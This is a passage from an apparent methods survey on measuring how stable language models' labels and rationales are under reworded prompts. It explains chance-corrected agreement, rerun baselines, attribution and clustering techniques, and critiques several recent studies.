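It is 0 for a post whose label never changes and 0.92 for a post with a two-to-one split, so the average over the 100 posts is 0.18. For two items $i$ and $j$ of the same class, consistency can be the overlap of their distributions:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left|p_i(c) - p_j(c)\right|$$

Sensitivity and consistency together help to locate a problem. If one of three prompts changes the label of every sarcastic post to "non-sarcastic", sensitivity is high because each post's labels split two to one, but consistency is 1 because the split is the same for every post. The fault then probably lies in that prompt. If the label changes for only some sarcastic posts, consistency is lower, and those posts deserve a closer look.

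High agreement doesn't make the labels correct. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* classifies consistent but wrong answers as bias or missing knowledge, and reserves the term "hallucination" for answers that vary.

### Agreement by chance

A model that labels almost everything sarcastic will agree with itself most of the time, whatever the prompt. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that would result from dealing out the same labels at random:

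$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For categories without an order, $D_o$ is the share of label pairs for the same item that differ. With two categories, $n_s$ "sarcastic" labels, $n_n$ "non-sarcastic" labels and $N$ labels in total,

$$D_e = \frac{2\, n_s\, n_n}{N(N-1)}$$

The table shows three invented models that each label ten posts under two prompt variants.

| Model | Sarcastic twice | Non-sarcastic twice | One of each | Raw agreement | $D_e$ | $\alpha$ |
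|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Skewed | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Constant | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

The balanced and skewed models have the same raw agreement but very different alphas. The skewed model labeled two posts "non-sarcastic", each under only one of the two prompt variants, so its agreement is no better than chance. The constant model gives every post the same label, so its observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance are both zero. Alpha is then undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

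Correcting for chance agreement matters in practice. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested models' answers to moral dilemmas with five paraphrases of each prompt. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9 per cent of cases, and pairwise agreement was 81 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.56. If the pairwise figure and kappa summarise the same data, chance alone would produce about 57 per cent agreement.

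### Differences that a rerun would also produce

Researchers have to subtract the rerun baseline before they can attribute changed labels to the wording.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model labels a post sarcastic under variant A, and $p_B$ the probability under B. One output from each variant will disagree with probability

$$D_{AB} = p_A(1 - p_B) + p_B(1 - p_A)$$

Two runs of A will disagree with probability $D_{AA} = 2p_A(1 - p_A)$, and two runs of B with probability $D_{BB} = 2p_B(1 - p_B)$. Subtracting the average of the rerun figures leaves only the effect of the wording:

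$$D_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{AA} + D_{BB}\right) = (p_A - p_B)^2$$

Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives the first with probability $p_A = 0.9$ under prompt A and $p_B = 0.6$ under prompt B, a reworded version of A. Its labels will differ between the two prompts 42 per cent of the time. Two runs of the same prompt will also differ, 18 per cent of the time for A and 48 per cent for B, an average of 33 per cent. The remaining 9 percentage points, equal to $(p_A - p_B)^2$, are due to the wording. Someone who reran only A would subtract 18 and attribute 24 points to the wording, so the baseline needs reruns of every prompt.

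*Greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes its most probable next word, makes reruns identical in principle, so the baseline is zero. But it can also make small effects of wording look large. If rewording lowers the probability of "sarcastic" from 0.51 to 0.49, the label changes.

Kang and colleagues show why a baseline is necessary even for people. They gave three participants true-or-false questions in eight formats that differed only in spacing and capital letters, and also presented the questions eight times in one format. One participant's inconsistency rate was 0.163 across the formats and 0.238 when the format stayed the same, so the first rate does not by itself show sensitivity to formatting. They attribute this participant's inconsistency to lapses of attention.

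The language models in the same study used greedy decoding, so lapses of this kind can't explain their inconsistency. Changing one formatting element made the answers inconsistent in about 10 or 11 per cent of cases, averaged over tasks, models and prompting strategies. GPT-4o was the most consistent model overall but changed some answers. Worked examples in the prompt and requests for step-by-step reasoning didn't make the answers more consistent.

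### How often do labels change?

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) tests how rewording a prompt affects eight open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models sorted 4,000 short news texts into four categories: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Each output had to contain a label, a supporting phrase copied from the text and three trigger terms, all in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote a base prompt and three rewordings with the same requirements, and ran each of the four prompts three times at a temperature of 0.2.

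They report pairwise agreement between the base prompt and each rewording, but setwise agreement for the reruns of the base prompt, so the two are not directly comparable. If a share $s$ of texts kept the same label in all three reruns, at most one of the three pairs of reruns matched for each remaining text. Pairwise rerun agreement therefore lies between $s$ and $s + (1 - s)/3$, and the last column of the table shows this range. All figures are percentages.

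| Model | Base prompt against each rewording | Same label in all three reruns | Implied pairwise agreement between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 82.7, 91.9, 93.9 | 87.8 | 87.8–91.9 |
| Mistral | 91.8, 92.8, 90.8 | 95.2 | 95.2–96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 94.1, 95.4, 95.3 | 97.7 | 97.7–98.5 |
| Falcon3 | 95.7, 95.1, 95.3 | 93.8 | 93.8–95.9 |
| Hermes 3 | 90.1, 96.0, 94.2 | 97.2 | 97.2–98.1 |
| Olmo 3 | 20.4, 30.4, 35.4 | 34.0 | 34.0–56.0 |
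| Granite 3.3 | 95.2, 91.0, 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.8–97.2 |
| LFM2 | 93.7, 92.9, 93.6 | 94.7 | 94.7–96.5 |

By these figures, rewording the prompt accounts for at most about 9 percentage points of disagreement for every model except Olmo 3. Falcon3's labels changed no more after a rewording than they might have if the same prompt had been run again. One rewording lowered Hermes 3's agreement by at least 7 points.

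Unreadable output makes these estimates less certain. For each model, the share of texts with a stable label across reruns is only 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points below the share with readable JSON in all three runs, so much of the apparent label instability between reruns may come from unreadable output. When comparing the base prompt with the rewordings, Maiti and Chowdhury used a looser procedure that could recover a label from broken JSON. The rerun agreement may therefore be too low by comparison, which would make the effect of rewording look smaller than it is.

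Maiti and Chowdhury conclude that rewording destabilises Olmo 3's classifications as well as its formatting. But only 34.7 per cent of texts had readable JSON in all three reruns, and 34.0 per cent had a stable label, so the model may have kept to the same label whenever it produced one.

Rewording the prompt often broke the output's JSON format without changing the label. Qwen2.5 produced readable JSON in 98.6 per cent of cases with the base prompt but only 31.2 per cent with one rewording. The labels from the two prompts still agreed in 94.1 per cent of cases. In one example, the model labelled a golf story "Sports" both times, but listed the trigger terms without the brackets that JSON requires. A program that compared rationales would have discarded more than two thirds of the pairs for this rewording.

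Larger models also respond to changes in the prompt. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 on whether a text supports or opposes a claim. GPT-5.2 was 91.9 per cent accurate on one dataset, Args.me, and 78.0 per cent on the other, UKP, which adds a category for texts that contain no argument. Rephrasing the prompt, taking a vote across several prompts and weighing the models' stated certainty typically improved accuracy by 2 to 8 points. The paper also lists instability under different prompts among the models' shared weaknesses.

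Voting can change a label only if the prompts disagree, so a 2-point gain from voting means at least 2 in 100 items got conflicting labels. The true number could be much higher, because some changes replace a right label with a wrong one. The effect of wording alone is also unclear, because the four prompts differed in length and detail, and two asked for a single letter while the other two asked for a verbal label.

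Some rewordings change the question. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) found that many models answer "Yes" more often when a question includes an expression that seeks agreement. Replacing a word with its antonym was particularly disruptive. "This post is sarcastic, isn't it?" and "Is the author being sincere?" should therefore not count as prompt variants of "Is this post sarcastic or non-sarcastic?"

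Individual labels can change even when the average doesn't. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things to protect first, for example a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Across 262 scenarios and four models, paraphrasing produced no statistically reliable shift in how often the models chose the living being. But that rate would also have stayed the same if ten answers had switched away from the living being and ten others had switched to it.

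### The sarcasm study

In the study the bus example comes from, Chen and colleagues measured label stability and rationale consistency. They had 12 open models with 2 to 76 billion parameters perform four tasks on each text-image pair.

| Task | What the model returns | How Chen and colleagues obtain the label |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic", a rationale and a confidence score | the model states it |
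| Three-way classification | the same, with "neutral" as a third option | the model states it |
| Sarcasm-centred scoring | a rationale and a score from 0 to 1 for the sarcastic reading | "sarcastic" if the score is above 0.5 |
| Literal-centred scoring | a rationale and a score from 0 to 1 for the literal reading | "sarcastic" if the score is below 0.5 |

Each task had three prompt variants, and decoding was greedy by default. The prompt limited the rationale to 150 words. When a model exceeded the context length, Chen and colleagues lowered the word limit in steps of ten and, if that failed, raised the temperature. Some comparisons may therefore involve changes in word limit or sampled output as well as wording.

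The binary prompt asked for the label before the rationale. In outputs that followed this order, differences between rationales could not have caused differences between labels.

Alpha was higher for the two classification tasks than for the two scoring tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that scoring results are less stable because scoring requires more nuanced reasoning. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters were generally more sensitive to the wording than those with more than 70 billion, though two small models, SmolVLM and Phi-3.5, were fairly consistent. Qwen2-VL models did best at every size.

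Skewed labels could also explain the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the labels from the three variants by majority vote and published the counts. Three of the 12 models gave a single label to more than 95 per cent of the items with a clear majority on binary classification, as did five on sarcasm-centred scoring and six on literal-centred scoring.

Disagreement lowers alpha much more when labels are this skewed. If two variants agree on 97 per cent of items, alpha is about 0.94 when half of all labels are "sarcastic" but about 0.23 when 98 per cent are. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that alpha can be unstable with extremely unequal classes. Publishing raw agreement as well would show whether the labels changed more often on the scoring tasks or only became more one-sided.

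The label changes at a score of 0.5, so a move from 0.49 to 0.51 changes it, while a move from 0.55 to 0.95 doesn't. If many of a model's scores are near 0.5, its labels will be unstable even when the scores barely change.

For rationales, the average BERTScores were between about 0.6 and 0.8, and for most models they were lower on the scoring tasks than on classification. As with the labels, Chen and colleagues explain this by saying that scoring calls for more subjective interpretation.

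The range of scores within each label may also contribute. A rationale for a sarcasm score of 0.55 will probably express more doubt than one for 0.95, but both scores are labeled "sarcastic". On the scoring tasks, two rationales with the same derived label can therefore support quite different assessments.

### What the same-label filter leaves out

Chen and colleagues applied the same-label filter, which has a cost: it removes comparisons from exactly those items on which the model is unstable.

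For the 100 posts from the start of this section, three prompt variants produce three pairs of rationales per post, or 300 in total. If we keep only the pairs whose labels match, all 240 pairs from the 80 stable posts remain. Each of the other 20 posts has only one pair left, the two rationales for the majority label. These unstable posts make up 20 per cent of the sample but supply only 7.7 per cent of the 260 remaining pairs.

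Suppose the remaining pairs score 0.80 on the stable posts and 0.60 on the unstable ones. The average is then 0.785 over pairs, or 0.76 if every post counts equally. Neither average includes the 40 discarded pairs, in which the model's rationales support opposite labels for the same post.

The missing posts are unlikely to be random. Kang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was usually more consistent across formats when it was more confident in its answer. The filter will therefore tend to remove pairs from posts on which the model was unsure, and its rationales for those posts may also vary more. If a rewording makes the model change its labels on more of these posts, the filter discards more of their pairs. The average similarity of the remaining pairs can then rise, making the model's rationales appear more consistent because its labels have become less stable.

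If every output has a label, the share of pairs that pass the filter equals pairwise label agreement, which is 86.7 per cent in this example. Publishing this share next to the rationale score would show how much the filter removed. A rationale score of 0.8 means something different when it is based on 98 per cent of pairs than when it is based on 60 per cent.

On binary classification, InternVL2-8B labeled all 2,409 items sarcastic under all three prompt variants, so alpha was undefined. Because the labels always matched, the filter removed none of the 7,227 pairs of rationales, and all could enter the rationale score. That score would not show that the model was wrong about all 1,372 non-sarcastic items.

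A model that gives every item the same label may also give much the same reason each time, such as an ironic contrast between the text and the image. Comparing its rationales for different items would reveal this, because they would be nearly as similar as its rationales for the same item under different prompts.

InternVL2-8B could distinguish between items when the task changed from classification to scoring. After majority voting, it labelled about 72 per cent of them sarcastic on sarcasm-centred scoring and 27 per cent on literal-centred scoring, so its constant answer was specific to the classification task. The three prompt variants use the same task description and analysis steps, so comparing them can't reveal a bias that comes from those shared parts.

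### Is 0.6 to 0.8 high or low?

Chen and colleagues describe the range as moderate stability. That interpretation needs a reference point, but they report no similarity scores for unrelated rationales, for rationales that defend opposite labels, or for reruns of the same prompt. They also do not name the encoder used for BERTScore or say whether they rescaled the scores.

The raw and rescaled scores in the persuasion study imply that random sentences would score about 0.83 before rescaling. If Chen and colleagues had used the same encoder without rescaling in the sarcasm study, their scores would mean that the rationales were less alike than random sentences. That is implausible for texts about the same item, so the study probably used a different encoder or rescaled the scores.

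If the scores were rescaled with a baseline of 0.83, the published range of 0.6 to 0.8 would correspond to raw scores of about 0.93 to 0.97, and the rationales would be very similar. If they came from a different encoder that scored unrelated rationales at 0.55, a score of 0.6 would indicate almost no relationship. The published scores are therefore more useful for comparing models and tasks than for judging how consistent the rationales are, and even those comparisons require knowing what share of pairs passed the filter.

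Texts with nearly identical embeddings can also perform differently when another model has to use them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examined written explanations of what individual features inside a language model respond to. The original explanations and three paraphrases had an average cosine similarity of about 0.945, compared with about 0.853 for explanations from different models. But the ranking of the versions by quality score often changed from one feature to the next. On one scoring method, with paraphrases by GPT-4o mini, the agreement between versions was 0.328 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the confidence interval included zero. Some of this variation is probably noise in the scoring.

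All 12 models in the sarcasm study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current models. Maiti and Chowdhury tested some newer models and collected a supporting phrase with each label. They checked whether the phrase was copied exactly and had the right length, but not whether the model chose the same phrase under different prompts.

### Combining labels and wording in one score

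In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) measured answers and response text together on five compact models from 2025. Their benchmark, ParaConsist, has 150 base queries and five variants of each, for a total of 900 prompts. The variants change the vocabulary or sentence structure, or expand on the meaning. The *Semantic Consistency Score* combines whether the answers agree, how similar the responses are according to sentence embeddings, and how stable their length is.

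Even at temperature zero, many variants made the models abandon the requested format, often by replying in conversational prose when the original prompt asked for only a label or a choice. About 22 per cent of the responses to such variants contained the correct label, and about 78 per cent contained no valid answer. Liu and Meng found that the type of task predicted this failure better than the model did.

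Counting unreadable responses as changed labels would greatly exaggerate label instability. But removing them all, as some automatic pipelines would, leaves a small and probably unrepresentative sample. An audit should count changed labels and unreadable responses separately.

The combined score hides this distinction and others. The table shows two invented models, with each component scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally.

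| Model | Answer agreement | Embedding similarity | Length stability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Q | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Model P often changes its answer but writes nearly the same text around it. Model Q always gives the same answer but varies the wording and length of its responses. Q is the better choice for anyone who needs reliable labels, but both models get the same combined score.

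The score's three components also overlap. Two opposite answers can have similar embeddings, which offsets part of their disagreement in the score. Differences in length can also affect the embeddings, in which case the score counts them twice. Reporting the components separately avoids these problems. Liu and Meng partly do this when they trace differences between models to answer consistency and length stability.

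### Stability without stated reasons

Another way to measure stability is to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the label, without using the model's written reasons. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. They call a set of these numerical contributions, or *attributions*, a "rationale", while the sarcasm study uses the word for a text.

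They compute attributions with SHAP, which removes words in different combinations and records how the output changes. If $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are visible and $N$ is the set of all words, the contribution of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

The formula averages the effect of adding word $i$ over every order of adding the words. Suppose only two parts of the bus post matter, "cancelled" and "Love how". The probability of "sarcastic" is 0.30 with neither, 0.50 with "cancelled" alone, 0.70 with "Love how" alone and 0.95 with both. "Love how" adds 0.40 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.425. By the same calculation, "cancelled" contributes 0.225. The two contributions sum to 0.65, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.95.

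Sakib and colleagues' *Explanation Stability Score* is the average cosine similarity between the attribution vectors of different inputs with the same label. They computed it for three small text classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the scores ranged from 0.005 to 0.22. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered BERT's score on one test set from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant drop. The researchers take the lower scores as a sign that explanations become less stable under paraphrase.

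The score differs from what the sarcasm study measured in two ways. First, Sakib and colleagues reworded the item and left the task unchanged, while Chen and colleagues reworded the task and left the item unchanged. Second, Sakib and colleagues averaged over pairs of different reviews, both before and after paraphrasing, so they never compared a review with its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews can be positive for different reasons, and the tenth word of one has no particular relation to the tenth word of the other. We should therefore expect a low score even from a model that applies the same standards to every review.

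Researchers could avoid these problems by comparing the attributions for a single post under two prompt variants, because the post's words would be the same in both. If "Love how" contributed most under variant A and "cancelled" contributed most under variant B, the comparison would show this difference even if the two rationales matched.

Such a comparison would still depend on the quality of the attributions. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that noise in SHAP, which they approximated with 100 evaluations per text, affects their score. To test the attributions, they masked the five words with the largest contributions. The probability of the predicted label fell by an average of about 1 to 2.5 percentage points for BERT and about 0.2 for RoBERTa. If those words had decided the label, the probability should have fallen much more.

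## What does clustering rationales add to comparing them in pairs?

A similarity score measures how much two rationales differ but doesn't identify the difference. For each task in the Automation Atlas, Garg and colleagues compared the rationale for a randomly drawn high-income country with the one for a randomly drawn low-income country. Only 0.4 per cent of the pairs were nearly identical. In 74.9 per cent, the rationales shared few words but had relatively similar embeddings, and the other 24.7 per cent were dissimilar on both measures. The model was evidently not repeating one text with a new country name, but the scores don't show whether rationales for poorer countries tend to cite missing machinery, missing records or something else.

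Clustering groups similar rationales, so researchers can count how often each kind of reason occurs and under which prompts. Suppose a model gives a different reason for 30 of 100 posts when the prompt is reworded. All 30 might change from "the tone clashes with the event" to "the writer exaggerates", or they might scatter over ten different reasons. The average pairwise similarity could be the same in both cases, but the cluster counts would differ. A uniform switch suggests that the new wording makes a particular reason more likely, whereas scatter may be just the variation expected from rerunning the same prompt.

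### The usual procedure

1. Mask label words, as in pairwise comparisons, and names.
2. Turn each rationale into an embedding.
3. Reduce the embeddings from hundreds of dimensions to a handful, usually with a program called UMAP.
4. Find dense groups of points, usually with an algorithm called HDBSCAN.
5. Read rationales from each cluster and name the reason they share.
6. Cross-tabulate the clusters with the labels, the items and the prompt variants.

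UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbours and then searches for a low-dimensional arrangement that keeps linked texts close together. This makes dense regions easier to find, because in hundreds of dimensions most points are about equally far apart. But UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, and it can split a continuous spread of texts into separate groups. A wide gap between two groups on a UMAP plot therefore doesn't mean that their reasons are very different.

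HDBSCAN treats a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. Write $d(a,b)$ for the distance between two points and $\kappa_m(a)$ for the distance from $a$ to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, which is large where points are sparse. The algorithm works with an adjusted distance:

$$d_m(a,b) = \max\left(\kappa_m(a),\; \kappa_m(b),\; d(a,b)\right)$$

The adjustment pushes isolated points away from everything else. HDBSCAN then joins points at ever larger distances and keeps the groups that persist over a long range of distances and reach a minimum size. The user doesn't choose the number of clusters in advance. Points that belong to no cluster count as noise and need their own row in the cross-tabulation. If 10 per cent of the rationales are noise under one prompt variant and 40 per cent under another, leaving them out would hide that difference.

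### When clusters follow the prompt's phrasing

Variant A of the sarcasm prompt asks about "this post" and variant B about "the author of the post". A model may echo these words, writing "The post praises ..." under A and "The author pretends ..." under B. Suppose it labels 100 posts sarcastic under both variants, and a person who reads all 200 rationales finds only two reasons. The clusters could look like this:

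| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 90 | 10 |
| Variant B | 10 | 90 |
| Reason: the tone clashes with the event | 60 | 60 |
| Reason: the writer exaggerates | 40 | 40 |

The bottom two rows show that the clusters are unrelated to the reasons. An analyst who saw only the top two rows might name the clusters "features of the text" and "the writer's intentions", and conclude that rewording the prompt changes how the model reasons.

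*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one classification reduces uncertainty about another. For clusters $c$ and variants $v$,

$$I(C;V) = \sum_{c,v} p(c,v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,v)}{p(c)\,p(v)}$$

In the example, identifying a rationale's cluster takes one bit of information, because there are two clusters of equal size. Knowing the variant provides 0.53 of that bit, and knowing the reason provides none.

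The mutual information between clusters and posts needs to be compared with a chance baseline, because each post has only two rationales. If coin flips assigned rationales to clusters, both rationales for a post would land in the same cluster about half the time, and the mutual information would be about 0.5 bits. Shuffling the cluster assignments many times and recalculating gives the right baseline. In this example, at most 20 posts can have both rationales in the same cluster, so the mutual information can't exceed 0.2 bits. The prompt's phrasing separates the two rationales for a post, so they share a cluster less often than they would by chance.

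High mutual information between the clusters and the prompt variants doesn't prove that only the phrasing changed, since a reworded prompt could also change the reasons. Subtracting each variant's average embedding before clustering removes constant differences in phrasing, but it also removes any reason that one variant consistently favours. It is safer to have a model restate every rationale in one fixed form, such as "feature of the post, and the label it supports", and cluster the restatements. If the clusters still follow the variants, phrasing is a less likely explanation.

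### Testing for the prompt without forming clusters

In the persuasion study, Lee and colleagues measured the prompt's influence on the embeddings directly. They had used seven prompts to collect training rationales about each image, and they wanted to know whether the seven produced distinct kinds of rationale. Most of the variation between such texts comes from the images themselves. To remove it, they subtracted the average embedding of all the rationales for an image from each of them:

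$$\tilde{e}_k(x) = e_k(x) - \frac{1}{K_x}\sum_{j=1}^{K_x} e_j(x)$$

Here $e_k(x)$ is the embedding of the rationale from prompt $k$ for image $x$, and $K_x$ is the number of rationales for that image. A test called PERMANOVA then gives $R^2$, the share of the remaining variation that lies between the prompts' averages. The table shows the results for rationales from two of the larger models, with three encoders.

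| Encoder | Qwen's rationales | Phi's rationales |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| MXBAI | 0.41 | 0.37 |

If the prompts made no difference, $R^2$ would be about 0.001 with this many images. To test significance, Lee and colleagues shuffled the prompt names among the rationales for each image 199 times. If $b$ of the shuffles match or exceed the observed result, then

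$$p = \frac{b + 1}{199 + 1}$$

The reported $p$-value is 0.005 in every case, the smallest that 199 shuffles allow, which means that no shuffle did as well as the real assignment. The $p$-value does not measure the size of the effect, which is why the $R^2$ matters.

These figures shouldn't be taken as typical of prompt variants, because the seven prompts asked for different things rather than rewording one request. One asked for one or two sentences, another for three or four, another for three visual elements with a reason for each, and two for both strengths and weaknesses. Qwen's rationales averaged 52 tokens under the tersest prompt and 164 under the longest. Differences in length and layout could account for much of the $R^2$. Lee and colleagues, who wanted varied rationales for training, conclude that their prompts do not yield interchangeable paraphrases, and the result supports this.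 An $R^2$ near 0.5 would be alarming in a study of real rewordings.

A low $R^2$ could hide changes in the reasons, because the test detects only shifts common to many items. Suppose variant B replaces "clash" with "exaggeration" for half the posts and does the reverse for the other half. The two changes cancel out in the averages, so $R^2$ stays close to zero even though every reason has changed. Cross-tabulating the clusters post by post would reveal the swaps.

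### How much the settings decide

The $R^2$ for Phi's rationales was 0.56 with one encoder and 0.37 with another. Lee and colleagues also used rank correlations to measure how well the encoders agreed on finer questions. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.96 for which pairs of prompts produced the most similar rationales, and 0.60 to 0.81 for which images had the most similar sets of rationales. Agreement was least dependable, at 0.51 to 0.89, for which pairs of prompts most often produced near-duplicates (rationales with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95). A fixed threshold works poorly for comparing encoders because each has its own scale. Clusters also depend on local distances, so researchers should repeat the analysis with a second encoder before trusting the clusters.

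Clustering can only find reasons that appear in enough explanations to meet the minimum cluster size. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian. After completing each questionnaire, the model had to explain how it had chosen its answers. The researchers removed stock phrases from the 1,976 explanations, embedded them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and applied UMAP and then HDBSCAN. They set the minimum cluster size to 150 and $m$, the number of neighbours in the density calculation, to 30 to get large, conservative clusters.

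With these settings, a reason given by only one model could not form a cluster. Each model answered each questionnaire three times at each of two or three temperature settings, so no model contributed more than 99 explanations. That is too few for a cluster, but a single questionnaire could supply up to 183, which is enough. Cross-tabulating the clusters with the models and the questionnaires would show whether a cluster represents a way of explaining answers or only the subject of one questionnaire.

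HDBSCAN found seven clusters, and an expert with a background in psychology read the explanations in each. Fedorinina and colleagues describe four themes:

- The model simulates a person's responses, usually those of an emotionally balanced person who avoids extreme answers.
- The model has no personal experience and relies on its training data.
- The model tries to avoid contradictions between its answers.
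- The answers do not come from a real person taking the test, but from a hypothetical, balanced one.

They suggest that models construct an "average" psychological profile from patterns in their training data.

However, the prompts had already introduced much of this content. The researchers told the model in the questionnaire prompt that it was a human taking a test, then asked it to describe how it modelled "subjective states or emotions" and which limitations of a language model had influenced its answers. A model that followed these instructions would write about simulated feelings and a lack of personal experience regardless of what had produced its answers. The researchers removed stock phrases about "language model limitations", but this took out some of the wording and not the topic. Asking only "Why did you choose these answers?" and clustering the results again would show which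 themes appear when the prompt doesn't suggest them.

Researchers can check some claims in the explanations against the answers. In one, o4-mini wrote that it had no real self on which to base preferences and therefore always answered "1". Comparing this claim with the completed questionnaire would show whether the explanation describes the answers correctly, although the stated motive could still be invented. Fedorinina and colleagues caution that explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

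The researchers report an average cohesion of 0.91 within the clusters and take this as a sign of high quality. That figure needs a baseline, because all the explanations respond to the same prompt and randomly chosen ones may be similar too. HDBSCAN also sets aside explanations that fit no cluster, which raises the cohesion of the rest, and the researchers don't report what share it set aside.

UMAP adds another source of variation because it uses random numbers. Changing the starting number (the *seed*) can arrange the same texts differently and so produce different clusters. HDBSCAN adds no randomness of its own. Fedorinina and colleagues do not report their UMAP settings or results for other seeds, so it is unclear whether another run would also have produced seven clusters.

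The analyst can easily check this by repeating the procedure with perhaps ten seeds and comparing the resulting clusterings two at a time with the *adjusted Rand index*. The index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of texts belongs together, corrected for chance. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Clusters that disappear when the seed changes are not worth naming.

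The cluster names also need checking, because a person who expects to find "irony" in a cluster will probably find some. A second reader can assign a fresh sample of rationales to the names without knowing which prompt variant each rationale came from. If these assignments often differ from the clusters, the names don't describe what the rationales in each cluster have in common.

### Finding reasons in one sample and counting them in another

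The Atlas offers a way to avoid relying on the clusters. Garg and colleagues looked for conditions that recur in the rationales when a task counts as exposed to automation in one country and unexposed in another. They made two similar comparisons among exposed tasks, one for tasks where technology would only replace workers and one for tasks where it would only assist them.

The researchers first removed the labels and replaced the names of countries, regions and income groups with a common placeholder. In a *discovery sample*, they embedded the rationales and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active features out of a large set. A rationale that gives several reasons can have several active features, whereas HDBSCAN assigns it to one cluster at most. With help from a language model, the researchers interpreted each feature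 by comparing rationales in which it was strongly active with contrasting examples.

They then fixed a list of 20 concepts for each of the three comparisons and coded whether each concept was present in 2,000 matched pairs that shared no rationales with the discovery sample. The two rationales in a pair concerned the same task but came with different labels. Reusing the discovery sample would have biased the results, because a search through many features will find some that differ between the groups by chance. The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction for testing 20 concepts at once, which required a $p$-value below $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. At the usual 5 per cent level, testing 20 concepts that did not differ between the groups would produce one false finding on average.

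Rationales for exposed labels more often mentioned capital equipment, structured records and digital systems, while those for unexposed labels more often mentioned local institutional knowledge, scattered information and trust-based exchange. For land-title checks, for example, the model described automation as more feasible where registries and verification rules are formal, and less feasible where the work depends on knowing the local office or on relationships with brokers.

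Some difference of this kind was inevitable, because a rationale for "exposed" has to cite conditions that make automation feasible and one for "unexposed" has to cite conditions that make it infeasible. The informative part is which conditions recur. But the model may mention digital records either because they affect its labels or because it tends to write about them whenever it describes a rich country. Garg and colleagues therefore present the patterns as hypotheses about production conditions, not as independent measures or causal estimates.

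The same design would work well for prompt variants. Researchers could find candidate reasons in the rationales for half of the posts, fix the list, and then code the rationales for the other half under variants A and B. For posts with the same label under both, they would compare how often each reason appears. A coder asked "Does this rationale cite a clash between the tone and the event?" can answer yes to both "The post praises ..." and "The author pretends ...", so rationales that echo the prompt would distort the results less than they do in clustering.

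### The entropy of reasons within a label

Clusters can also show how varied the reasons for a single item are. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to estimate how uncertain a model is about an answer. The model answers the same question several times, and an inference model groups the answers by meaning. An answer joins an existing group if it and a member of that group entail each other. Otherwise it starts a new group. A simple version of the score is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, the same measure used for variation in an item's labels.

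The answers "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group, so a model that gives only these two has an entropy of zero. If half its answers are "Lyon", the entropy is one bit.

Full rationales are harder to cluster, because two statements of the same reason rarely entail each other. Nearly every rationale would form its own group, and the entropy would be close to its maximum however stable the reasons were. The order of the texts can also affect the groups, since a rationale may match one member of a group but not another. Reducing each rationale to a short statement of its reason works better, as does having a judge model match it to a fixed list of reasons.

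To calculate the entropy of reasons within a label, take all the outputs for item $i$ that have the label $y$, and let $q_i(k \mid y)$ be the share that give reason $k$:

$$H_i(y) = -\sum_k q_i(k \mid y)\,\log_2 q_i(k \mid y)$$

Suppose a model labels the bus post ten times under each of two prompt variants, and chooses "sarcastic" eight times under each. Of these 16 "sarcastic" outputs, 12 cite the clash between the tone and the event, and four cite the word "again". The entropy of reasons within the label "sarcastic" is then 0.81 bits. The four "non-sarcastic" outputs all say that the writer enjoys walking, so the entropy within that label is zero. Calculating entropy separately for each label serves the same purpose as the same-label filter.

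The 0.81 bits include variation between prompts and variation between reruns of the same prompt. The entropy within each prompt variant, averaged across variants, measures the variation between reruns. Subtracting that average from the total leaves the variation between prompts.

| Reasons under A | Reasons under B | Total entropy | Average within variants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 clash | 4 clash, 4 "again" | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
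| 6 clash, 2 "again" | 6 clash, 2 "again" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

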